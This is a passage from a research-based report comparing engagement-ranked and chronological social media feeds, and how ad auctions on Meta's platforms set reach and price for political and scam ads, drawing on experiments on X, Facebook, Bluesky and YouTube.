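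A reader's own politics can affect how hostile a tweet seems, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets and got similar results. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, but the ranked feed was more partisan and more hostile for both left-leaning and right-leaning participants.

Twitter's formula contained much more than predicted engagement, so this comparison tests the whole system. William Brady and colleagues instead wrote their own ranking code for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly gave each one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the US presidential election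 of November 2024. One feed imitated X and Meta by ranking posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third used a redesigned ranking that reduced the influence of extreme users.

The engagement feed showed about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more afterwards. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the post-election increase for political posts alone at 57.3 per cent, so the 80 per cent figure probably describes outrage better than politics. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If the same was true of the chronological feeds, nearly four in ten posts in the engagement feed were political after the election.

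This is the best evidence that ranking by engagement itself promotes outrage, because the researchers controlled the code and assigned the feeds at random. But they tested only one formula, on a network whose users lean left.

Hardly any participants engaged with toxic or outraged posts, according to Kellogg Insight. A small group of very active users did, and their reactions affected what the ranking showed everyone else. This resembles the model by Germano and colleagues, in which people with extreme views do most of the liking and sharing.

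Facebook's ranking also favoured hostile posts. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues ran an experiment with Meta on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. They gave some participants a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the usual ranked one. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that Facebook's chronological feed contained less uncivil and hateful content.

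### Politics and untrustworthy sources

Facebook's ranked feed showed people more incivility than the chronological feed, but less political content and much less from untrustworthy sources, meaning those that other users had repeatedly reported or that Meta otherwise distrusted. According to Kelly, in *Chronological feeds won’t fix platform polarization, new Meta-backed research suggests*, the chronological feed contained 15.2 per cent more political content than the ranked feed and 68.8 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources.

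Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Meta changed the ranked feed partway through the experiment. Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures in response to the election of 3 November 2020, to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. Bagchi and colleagues used separate Meta data on views of news articles from more than a thousand outlets, and found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent in the period when the measures could have had an effect, which lasted until early March 2021. About seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks (24 September to 23 December 2020) fell in that period.

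The objection probably affects the size of the result more than its direction. The chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content was about 69 per cent higher than the ranked feed's. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed unchanged, the chronological share would still have been about 28 per cent higher without them. The right correction may be smaller, because the measures covered only about half the experiment, or larger, because a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of their effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted posts from accounts with two or more reports against them.

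Some of the measures addressed hostility as well as misinformation. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* describes 12 of the 63, which came to light in a leaked memo from the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol. Several reduced a post's distribution in proportion to its estimated likelihood of being hate speech or incitement to violence, so a post that the software rated 70 per cent likely to be hate speech would lose 70 per cent of its distribution. Such measures should have made the ranked feed more civil than usual, but it was still less civil than the chronological feed. The usual gap may therefore have been wider than the experiment found.

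Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time and that their conclusions stood. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* also reports that Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

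The reply is correct, but others have drawn broader conclusions from the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues point to *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review of behavioural research by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024). The review describes three common beliefs as mistaken: that people see a lot of problematic content on average, that algorithms are largely responsible for what they see of it, and that social media is a primary cause of polarisation. Facebook's ranked feed in late 2020 is weak evidence against the second belief, because Meta had temporarily adjusted it to suppress problematic content.

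### Which accounts gain

X's ranked feed showed a smaller share of posts from news organisations than its chronological feed did. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in the summer of 2023, reported in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, in which several hundred US users let a browser extension capture the first 100 posts they would see in each of the two feeds. The table shows what share of posts came from each of three kinds of account, and what share had a political leaning.

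| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Ranking increased conservative posts more than liberal ones, though liberal posts remained almost twice as common. About one in forty posts was an extra conservative one. Entertainment gained the most, so a feed can become more engaging without becoming more political, and only some of the posts it adds are provocative.

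Efstratiou and colleagues used feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected a few months earlier to study which accounts gained reach from ranking. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of them would see each account. Elon Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179. Six of the ten accounts that reached the most people in the chronological feed were news outlets, such as the New York Times and Fox News. None of the six was in the ranked feed's top ten, which included several political commentators.

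Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feed and left-leaning accounts lost it, whichever party the reader supported. But the advantage for right-leaning accounts disappeared when Efstratiou and colleagues adjusted for how agitating their posts were, what kind of verification badge they had, and whether Musk had replied to them or reposted them. Accounts that posted more about politics lost visibility. This suggests that Twitter's ranking favoured a provocative style and attention from Musk more than a political position.

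The adjustment may remove too much, though. If Musk replied to accounts because they were right-leaning, and his attention then raised their visibility, the platform did indirectly favour their politics. The analysis also finds only correlations in one fortnight of data, so it can't show that an account would gain by posting something more agitating.

Left-leaning and right-leaning participants saw more of the same accounts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so by this measure the ranked feed was less divisive. The overlap was probably greater because ranking concentrated everyone's attention on a few popular accounts. People's choices of whom to follow separated them more than the ranking did.

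YouTube's recommendations can also lead away from contentious subjects. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms*, used software to open videos about territorial disputes in the South China Sea and follow YouTube's recommendations. The browser had no account, viewing history or cookies. For Shorts, YouTube's short-video format, the software played each video for 3, 15 or 60 seconds. Recommendations for Shorts shifted towards engaging but less varied content more quickly than those for long videos. Two of the three researchers had previously found that Shorts recommendations drift from serious topics towards entertainment.

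This finding counts against the idea that engagement ranking always leads viewers to angrier political content. An amusing video can hold attention as well as a hostile one. But the audit compared later recommendations with the videos it started from, and had no chronological feed as a baseline. The simulated viewer also never argued in the comments, so YouTube had no record of angry reactions to learn from. A real person with such a record might get very different recommendations.

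### Whether people want the extra posts

To test whether a ranked feed shows more hostile posts because people like reading them, Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. On average, participants rated the ranked feed's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological feed's, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. People had spent more time on Twitter with the ranked feed in earlier experiments, so the company's own measure of success would not have revealed that the feed's political selections were worse.

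These ratings are stated preferences, and people may give more high-minded answers in a survey than they would in private. That could partly explain why they rated angry political tweets lower, but it doesn't easily explain why they rated the other tweets in the ranked feed highly enough to give that feed a small lead overall.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's feeds with their stated values. The researchers recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant completed a standard questionnaire about 19 values, from humility to hedonism. They then measured which values the posts in each participant's "For You" and "Following" feeds expressed.

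Most of the accounts people followed posted in line with their followers' values, but the posts that X's ranking was most likely to promote tended to conflict with those values. In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, researchers report that X was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others, being dependable or protecting nature.

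The researchers think replies explain the conflict. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they often replied to posts that didn't. Replies were only 6.8 per cent of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but they appeared to influence the ranking more than likes did. If a reply was worth 27 likes, as in 2023, and all the other interactions were likes, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the points. Stanford University's summary that people engage more with content they disagree with is too broad, because the finding applies only to replies.

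A simpler explanation for some of the results is that X promotes posts about tradition and security to everybody, for whatever reason. Its feed would then conflict more with the values of people who care less about those things. The conflict was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers attribute this to Democrats replying to posts they object to more strongly, but Epstein told 404 Media that X may have more right-wing content. The study was observational, so it can't separate these explanations. A post can also conflict with someone's values without being hostile, as when a cheerful post about a church wedding expresses tradition.

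Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely accepted the explanation about replies. He said that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that X had recently given this prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level. He gave no data. X's published code raises the reply weight for mutual followers by 15 points, which makes it only four times as large. The change moves friends' posts up the feed and so pushes provocative posts by strangers further down.

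### What people feel and believe afterwards

In the Twitter study, participants felt angrier after reading tweets from the ranked feed than after reading chronological ones, by 0.27 standard deviations. They also felt slightly more sad, anxious and happy. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people feel better, because platforms test whether their rankings bring people back, but only the happiness result fitted that prediction. Participants also felt worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and a little better about their own. These were reactions to single tweets, seconds after reading them, and may not have lasted.

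The Bluesky experiment followed people for longer and asked them every week about their network. Those with the engagement feed came to overestimate how much the people in their network disliked the other party. They also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, but the two university accounts differ on the direction of the error. According to Kellogg Insight, participants thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. In Northwestern University's version, Brady says they thought it was more tolerant. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with his explanation that toxic posts often start fights, which lead readers to conclude that others disapprove of such posts.

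*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four earlier experiments with 7,295 people and a simulated social network. Engagement ranking filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts, and participants came to overestimate the norm for such content. On a real network, people can read the objections too, which would also explain why the result surprised the researchers.

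Participants on Bluesky did not significantly change how much they posted, liked or shared, or what kind of content they engaged with. This is evidence against the idea that reading an angrier feed for two months makes ordinary users write angrier posts. The study did not test whether people write angrier posts when doing so gets them a bigger audience.

On Facebook and Instagram, three months with a chronological feed produced no significant change in political knowledge, issue polarisation or affective polarisation. Princeton SPIA defines issue polarisation as disagreement about policies, and *affective polarisation* as the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. There was no significant change even though the feeds differed a great deal and people used the chronological one less. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *First Four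 Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, participants with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time per day than the average US user, and those with the chronological feed 37 per cent more, so the chronological group spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group.

A companion experiment removed reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. These people saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, and their opinions didn't change either. But they knew less about the news, because most reshared news came from trustworthy sources.

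Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the project, told Kelly they don't know why attitudes stayed the same. They suggested that three months may be too short, or that television and newspapers matter more. The experiment also began after most participants had presumably been reading ranked feeds for years.

### Switching ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested whether starting to use a ranked feed has a different effect from stopping. X let people choose between the two feeds in 2023, so the researchers could recruit both kinds of user without the company's help. About three-quarters of the 4,965 participants had been using the ranked feed and one-quarter the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one feed for seven weeks and paid them to stick to it. About 85 per cent said they had mostly or always done so.

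Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved several of their political opinions in a conservative direction, but the reverse switch changed almost nothing.

| | Kept chronological feed | Switched ranking on | Kept ranked feed | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | **25.2%** | 23.4% | 22.4% |
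| Don't have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | **40.9%** | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow conservative accounts on X | 8.0% | **11.7%** | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched ranking on also gave more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. A combined index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. When people switched ranking off, it moved only 0.02 in the same direction. That half of the experiment included more than 3,700 people, enough to detect a reversal of 0.12.

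Seven weeks of ranking brought the new users' opinions roughly in line with those of long-standing users of the ranked feed. This is consistent with ranking having changed the long-standing users' opinions before the study began, but it doesn't prove it, because people who choose a chronological feed also tend to be older and better educated.

The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Suppose a woman with a chronological feed follows her friends and two newspapers. She switches ranking on, and X shows her a post by a conservative activist she has never heard of. She likes it and follows the activist. If she later returns to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will appear there, because it shows everyone she follows. A man who has used the ranked feed for years may have followed the same activist long ago. If so, the activist's posts will stay in his feed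 when he switches ranking off.

The data support several steps of this explanation. People who switched ranking on were more likely to follow conservative activists, and people who switched it off didn't unfollow them. The researchers also reconstructed the chronological feeds that participants would have had at the end of the experiment. Among people who started with the chronological feed, those who switched ranking on would have seen 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in these reconstructed feeds than those who didn't. These groups did not differ in this way before the experiment.

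The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started with a chronological feed, so the rise from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent represents about ten people. Giving more weight to participants who resembled the other group didn't remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may also differ in ways that nobody measured. For example, people who turn off a platform's default ranking may react more strongly when it comes back on.

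Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents in 2021, made a related objection to the Facebook experiment. She told Stars and Stripes (2023) that by the autumn of 2020 thousands of users had already joined very large groups, whose posts would have filled their chronological feeds. If ranking had helped those groups grow, a chronological feed in 2020 still reflected some of ranking's effects. Experiments in which people leave Facebook altogether also remove the posts of followed accounts, and one from 2018 did reduce polarisation of views on policy.

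When people on X switched ranking on, neither their affective polarisation nor the party they identified with changed, so the accounts they followed can't explain why polarisation stayed the same. Dislike of the other party may be too settled to change in seven weeks, though researchers did shift it by reordering people's X feeds according to how hostile the posts were. The opinions that changed were about recent events, which people may have been less sure about.

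The experiment also doesn't show that outrage changed anyone's mind, because the researchers classified posts by political leaning and type of account, not by hostility. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change in opinion, while Democrats' opinions barely changed. This looks more like people who were already receptive being persuaded than people reacting to provocative posts.

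### Why the results differ

The studies agree more about hostility than about politics. Ranked feeds contained more hostile or outraged posts on Twitter, Facebook and Bluesky. They contained more political posts on Bluesky, slightly more on X and fewer on Facebook. Different ranking formulas could explain the mixed results on politics. Researchers built the Bluesky feed to maximise engagement, whereas Facebook's formula in 2020 also included measures to limit some kinds of content. The Bluesky results are therefore a better guide to the effects of engagement ranking alone, while Facebook's results reflect one company's mixture of goals.

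A ranking's effect can change over time even when its code stays the same. On Bluesky, the extra outrage and politics in the engagement feed doubled after the election, so an audit of the same ranking in a quiet month could have found a much smaller effect. X's leadership and ranking weights have both changed since 2023, so the Twitter and X results may not hold for the feed of late 2026.

The chronological feed's bias towards frequent posters also affects the results. News organisations post all day, which could account for part of the fall in their share on X. A ranking that limited each account to a few posts would also have reduced their share, even if it did not favour activists or entertainers. Similarly, large and busy Facebook groups could have filled the chronological feed with political posts, making the ranked feed look less political by comparison.

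Ranked feeds can also differ from chronological ones by including posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Suppose 4 per cent of posts by the accounts someone follows are hostile, and 8 per cent of the strangers' posts the platform selects are. If strangers supply half of the ranked feed, 6 per cent of its posts are hostile, so it amplifies hostility by a factor of 1.5. This can happen even if the platform leaves the followed accounts' posts in chronological order. X's "For You" feed both adds strangers' posts and reorders the rest, so comparing it with the "Following" feed measures the combined effect of both changes.

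The strangers' posts that ranking adds also tend to be popular. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, the median post had 40 likes in the chronological feed and 933 in the ranked one. A typical post from a friend therefore competes with posts that many more people have already liked. If most of the ranked feed's extra hostility comes from strangers' posts, showing fewer of them would reduce it more than lowering the weight on replies would.

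## What ad delivery does to the reach and price of different ads

Few studies isolate an ad's emotional tone, so there is little direct evidence on whether platforms favour provocative ads. Most studies measure who sees an ad and how much it costs to reach them. Nearly all of them cover Facebook and Instagram, and many focus on political ads, partly because Meta keeps a public archive of those.

### Sanders ads, Trump ads and neutral ads

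For *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent over $13,000 on Facebook ads to find out whom the platform would show them to. They ran three ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and objective: one for Bernie Sanders, who was seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, one for Donald Trump, and a neutral one that encouraged people to vote.

Facebook tells advertisers where an ad's viewers live, but not how they vote. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's public voter records to upload a list of registered Democrats from one part of the state and Republicans from the rest, so that a viewer's location revealed their party. They also ran the ads with the two parts swapped, so that regional differences would not distort the result.

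The researchers asked Facebook to optimise the ads for link clicks. Facebook showed the Sanders ad to an audience that was about 69 per cent Democratic, compared with 47 per cent for the neutral ad and 39 per cent for the Trump ad.

When the researchers uploaded lists of campaign donors instead, the three audiences did not differ significantly. This is odd, because donors are more committed than ordinary voters. Ali and colleagues suggest that Facebook may have known too little about these donors. The skew returned when the researchers used Facebook's own labels for people likely to engage with liberal or conservative content. It appeared in every version they tried, even though they now asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, whether or not those people clicked.

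They then ran the ads for a week, with a limit of one showing per person, so that Facebook would have to move on from the people it preferred to show each ad to. These are the results for an audience that Facebook considered conservative:

| Ad | People reached on day one | Cost per 1,000 impressions on day one | People reached in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 7,588 | $10.98 | 21,792 |
| Neutral | 6,584 | $12.65 | about 23,000 |
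| Sanders | 4,772 | $15.39 | 17,964 |

By the end of the week, the Trump ad had cost over $40 per thousand liberals reached, compared with $21 for the Sanders ad.

Each ad became more expensive to show as it reached more of its audience. Showing the Sanders ad to the first thousand liberals cost about $5, and to the first thousand conservatives about $10. After it had reached 10,000 people in each group, the next thousand cost about $15 for liberals and $37 for conservatives. A campaign that wants to persuade its opponents therefore pays more from the start, and the difference in price grows as it reaches more of them. The campaign may not notice, because Facebook doesn't break down its reports by political leaning.

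### Ads that differed only to Facebook's software

The skew could have arisen because people reacted differently to the ads and Facebook adjusted delivery in response. To test this, the researchers made three copies of an ad with an American flag and a call to register to vote. The copies looked identical, and anyone who clicked on one went to the same neutral government page. But when Facebook's software followed the link to classify the ad, the researchers' server sent it the Trump campaign's website for one copy, the Sanders campaign's for another and a neutral page for the third.

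People had no reason to react differently to the three copies, but Facebook showed them to different audiences. The copy that seemed to link to Sanders's site cost 1.5 times as much as the Trump copy to reach the same number of conservatives. The Trump copy cost 1.2 times as much as the Sanders copy to reach the same number of liberals.

Facebook must therefore have made part of its decision before anyone reacted to these ads, though past engagement with other ads could still have influenced it. If conservatives had rarely clicked on ads that linked to Democratic websites, a new ad with such a link could have started with a low estimated action rate.

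In the week-long test, the neutral ad drew less engagement than either partisan ad but eventually reached more people at a lower price. This doesn't fit the idea that ads reach more people when they draw more reactions. Conservatives shared the Sanders ad about eleven times as often as the neutral one (0.34 per cent against 0.03 per cent), but it was still the most expensive ad to show them.

The campaign objective may explain this. The researchers chose reach, so a high chance of a share should have added little to an ad's total value in the auction. If they had chosen reactions, the partisan ads might have been cheaper. The kind of reaction may also matter, since ads with a larger proportion of "like" and "love" reactions had lower prices (a correlation of −0.91). But the test had only six combinations of ad and audience, and people who agreed with an ad were cheaper to reach and more likely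 to "love" it.

The Sanders and Trump ads were partisan, but neither was designed to be angrier than the other, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of anger. Meta has also replaced much of its ad system since 2019.

### What different parties pay

*Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) analysed 81,549 ads from the 2021 German federal election. The ads cost €9.8 million and produced more than 1.1 billion impressions. Ads for the far-right AfD averaged 203 impressions per euro, those for the liberal FDP 182 and those for the Greens 36. At these rates, a thousand impressions cost the AfD about €5 and the Greens about €28.

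These averages only weakly support Bär and colleagues' conclusion that Meta's algorithm favours populist parties, because the FDP, which is not usually called populist, did almost as well as the AfD. The parties also chose their own ads, dates and audiences. For example, ads that excluded more kinds of people got fewer impressions per euro, so a party that used more exclusions would pay more per impression even under a neutral algorithm.

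The ads also reached different people from those the parties had targeted. The AfD reached 12.9 per cent more men than it had targeted, while the Greens reached 5 per cent more women and 8 per cent fewer men. The AfD is more popular with older men and the Greens with younger women, so this fits the American experiment's finding that Facebook shows ads to people likely to agree with them.

A similar gap between parties exists in the United States. *How Do US Congress Members Advertise Climate Change* (2023) found that Republican members of Congress got more impressions per dollar than Democrats on Meta's platforms between 2018 and 2021, both for climate ads and for all their ads. Meta did not publish full targeting details for these ads, so the gap may exist because Republicans chose cheaper audiences.

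In *The Cost of Reach*, Votta, Dobber and colleagues (2024) worked with three Dutch parties during the 2022 municipal elections to compare ad prices without differences in content. The parties' official accounts ran 135 ads at the same time, aimed at nine audiences, with identical text, pictures, settings and daily budgets. One party paid 9.24 to 10.74 per cent less per thousand users. Because the content was identical, the discount probably came from something about the party's account, such as its followers or how people had responded to its earlier ads.

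Votta and colleagues had expected parties to pay less to reach audiences to whom they were relevant, but prices did not always follow that pattern. Women, people aged 18 to 24 and people with less education cost more to reach. In Germany, however, ads aimed only at women or at people aged 18 to 24 tended to get more impressions per euro, so the price of reaching these groups probably does not explain the Greens' high costs.

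The studies can attribute differences in price or audience to different things.

| Comparison | What differed | What could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues, candidate ads | The ad and the page it linked to | Content, but not tone in particular |
| Ali and colleagues, identical-looking ads | The page that Facebook's software saw | Facebook's classification of the page |
| Bär and colleagues, German parties | Ads, parties, audiences, dates and settings | Any of these |
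| Votta and colleagues, Dutch parties | The party's account | The advertiser |
| Votta and colleagues, Dutch audiences | The audience | The audience |

With the ads held constant, the Dutch discount was about 10 per cent. In Germany, the AfD's ads got more than five times as many impressions per euro as the Greens'. The parties and countries differ, but the contrast suggests that most of the German gap comes from what the parties advertised and to whom, not from Meta's treatment of the parties themselves.

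### Political ads and votes in 2020

Even large differences in reach would matter little to an election if political ads didn't affect the people who saw them. Hunt Allcott and colleagues worked with Meta to test whether such ads had an effect before the 2020 US presidential election, and the Cato Institute published a summary of the study. For six weeks, they replaced all political ads in some users' feeds with other ads. The average Facebook participant saw 72 different political ads a total of 132 times in that period.

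Removing all political ads had no significant effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, opinions of Trump or belief that the election was legitimate. The estimates were precise enough to rule out fairly small effects. The researchers also found no significant effects among people who would have seen many political ads. In a separate comparison, removing only the ads aimed at lists of named people seemed to raise reported votes for Trump slightly. The researchers suspect this result was due to chance, because removing all political ads did not have that effect.

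As in Ali and colleagues' experiment, Democrats mostly saw Democratic ads and Republicans mostly saw Republican ones. But here the campaigns probably caused much of the skew. About 62 per cent of the political ad impressions on Facebook went to people on lists that advertisers had supplied, and 46 per cent of the presidential ones asked for donations, which usually come from supporters. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. The effects may therefore have been small partly because few of the ads tried to change anyone's mind.

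Even a small effect per person could have been good value, because the ads cost an average of only $25.10 per thousand impressions. The experiment could rule out only gains above 30 net votes per $1,000, and earlier research estimated that television ads gain about 6. Facebook ads could therefore have been worthless or better value than television.

### Paying for reactions

Donati and Song (2026) give the clearest example of what happens when an advertiser asks for reactions, in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*. In January and February 2025, they worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, to advertise posts on five topics, including voter suppression and police reform. They asked Facebook to show the ads to the people most likely to react, comment or share. The ads reached about 135,000 people and drew 12,000 reactions, 1,500 direct comments and 650 shares.

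| | Areas where under 30% voted Republican | Areas where over 70% voted Republican |
|---|---|---|
| People reached who reacted with an emoji | about 10% | 7.5% |
| People reached who commented | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Comments that were negative | 56% | nearly 80% |
| Comments that were offensive | 35% | almost 50% |

GPT-4 labelled the comments. At most about one in nine offered any information, and supportive comments came from only about 0.3 per cent of the people reached in either kind of area. The extra comments in conservative areas were therefore mostly hostile to the message, though they counted as successes by the campaign's own measure.

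All the ads supported the same cause, so the campaign can't show whether calmer ads would have drawn fewer insults. Donati and Song also don't attribute differences between the topics to content, because Facebook chose who saw each ad partly by predicting how people would react.

In March and April they advertised one of the topics, environmental justice, to about a million other people, this time with reach as the objective. Only 0.02 per cent reacted, commented or shared. The earlier campaign drew about 10.5 such responses for every 100 people reached, several hundred times as many. Clicks on the link fell much less, from about 1.3 per cent to 0.24 per cent. The two campaigns differed in other ways, such as the range of topics and how thoroughly they covered each area, but the gap in reactions is so large that the objective probably caused much of it. If so, asking for reactions mainly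 found people who react, and to a lesser extent people interested enough to follow the link.

Donati and Song also used the later campaign to test how hostile comments affect an ad's performance. They randomly divided people between four versions of the ad: one with no visible comments, one with two supportive comments, one with two opposing comments and one with one of each. They hid all new comments to keep the versions as designed. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised the click-through rate by 15 per cent, or about three clicks per 10,000 people. They also raised reactions, comments and shares by 43 per cent, though this was less than one extra response per 10,000 people. Supportive comments had little effect on clicks or responses.

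The cost per click fell in proportion, so the ad with opposing comments looked like better value. But in a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments reduced donations to the organisation by 7.2 per cent, an effect that an advertiser tracking only clicks would have missed.

If the campaign had been optimised for clicks, the extra clicks could also have raised the ad's estimated action rate and helped it win more auctions. A provocative ad could then gain reach by attracting clicks from critics. The experiment didn't test this because its campaign was optimised for reach.

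### Scam ads

Scammers compete in the same auctions as other advertisers. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces a November 2025 Reuters investigation by Horwitz, based on internal Meta documents. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling and banned medical products. Meta estimated in another document that its users saw 15 billion scam ads with clear signs of fraud every day, and in a third that such ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

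Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. In 2024 it began to make advertisers it suspected with less certainty pay more to win an auction, a measure it called "penalty bids". As with the quality penalty on the lamp ad, a suspect's ad wins less often but costs more when it does win. If a penalty raised the price of these impressions by 60 per cent and Meta sold 37.5 per cent fewer of them, it would earn the same amount. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that in tests the penalties reduced reports of scams and slightly reduced total ad revenue, which would mean that Meta did not profit from them overall.

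According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system takes a click as a sign of interest. Reuters gave no figure for how many more. Feeds have the same loop, but in advertising it tends to concentrate scams on the people most likely to fall for them. Bidding for purchases instead of clicks might not help, because a victim's payment can look like an ordinary sale.

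The number of scam ads also depends on how hard Meta tries to remove them. In a second article, Reuters reported that scams and other banned ads made up about 19 per cent of Meta's ad revenue from China. A special team cut that share to 9 per cent in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

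According to a document from February 2025, the staff who vet suspicious advertisers were not allowed to cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million. Stone said this was not a hard limit. He called the 10 per cent projection "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. The fall in reports is better evidence of progress than the removals, since Meta could remove more scam ads because scammers were submitting more.

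Santa Clara County in California sued Meta over scam ads in May 2026, and Rhode Island followed in October. The Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* that Meta's targeting and optimisation tools helped scammers find the people most likely to respond. Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that Meta called the Rhode Island lawsuit "unfounded".

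Meta has won some private cases over scam ads. A judge dismissed one about fraudulent investment ads because federal securities law barred the claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports another dismissal in June 2026.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam ads. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), there were millions of these ads, with billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission criticised how Meta assessed the risk, detected fake accounts and handled users' reports. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles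 scam ads* (2026), and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

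## How publishers, creators and text generators adapt to what is rewarded

Feeds rank existing posts, and ad auctions choose among existing ads. The people who make these posts and ads can see which ones did well, and many respond by making more like them. If enough of them do, ranking affects what gets made as well as the order in which it appears.

### What experiments on readers leave out

*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes engagement ranking as a selection environment. Some messages get more reach, the people who post learn which ones spread, and the mix of messages available to everyone gradually changes. Clementson argues that this can do serious harm even if ranked feeds barely change their readers' opinions.

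The evidence for strong short-term persuasion is thin. The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment found no significant change in the political attitudes it measured, though the later experiment on X found some. A further experiment, published in July 2026, showed more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users about 70 per cent less content from untrustworthy sources for three months. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarisation, even among people who had seen the most misinformation beforehand. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher warns that platforms may use the result to clear themselves of blame.

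Experiments like these change what some readers see but do not affect publishers. Suppose 10 per cent of the posts that publishers write are hostile. A platform then introduces a ranking that amplifies hostile posts by a factor of 1.5, and publishers adapt by raising the share they write to 20 per cent. A researcher later gives half the readers a chronological feed. Hostile posts make up 30 per cent of the ranked feed and 20 per cent of the chronological one, so the experiment can detect only the effect of a 10-point difference. Compared with before the ranking was introduced, the share of hostile posts is 20 points higher in the ranked feed and 10 points higher in the chronological one.

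Small advantages can also build up. If hostile posts get 10 per cent more reach than others, and publishers set each month's mix of posts in proportion to the reach each kind got the month before, hostile posts grow from 10 per cent to about 43 per cent of the total in 20 months. Real publishers' reputations and tastes would slow or stop this growth.

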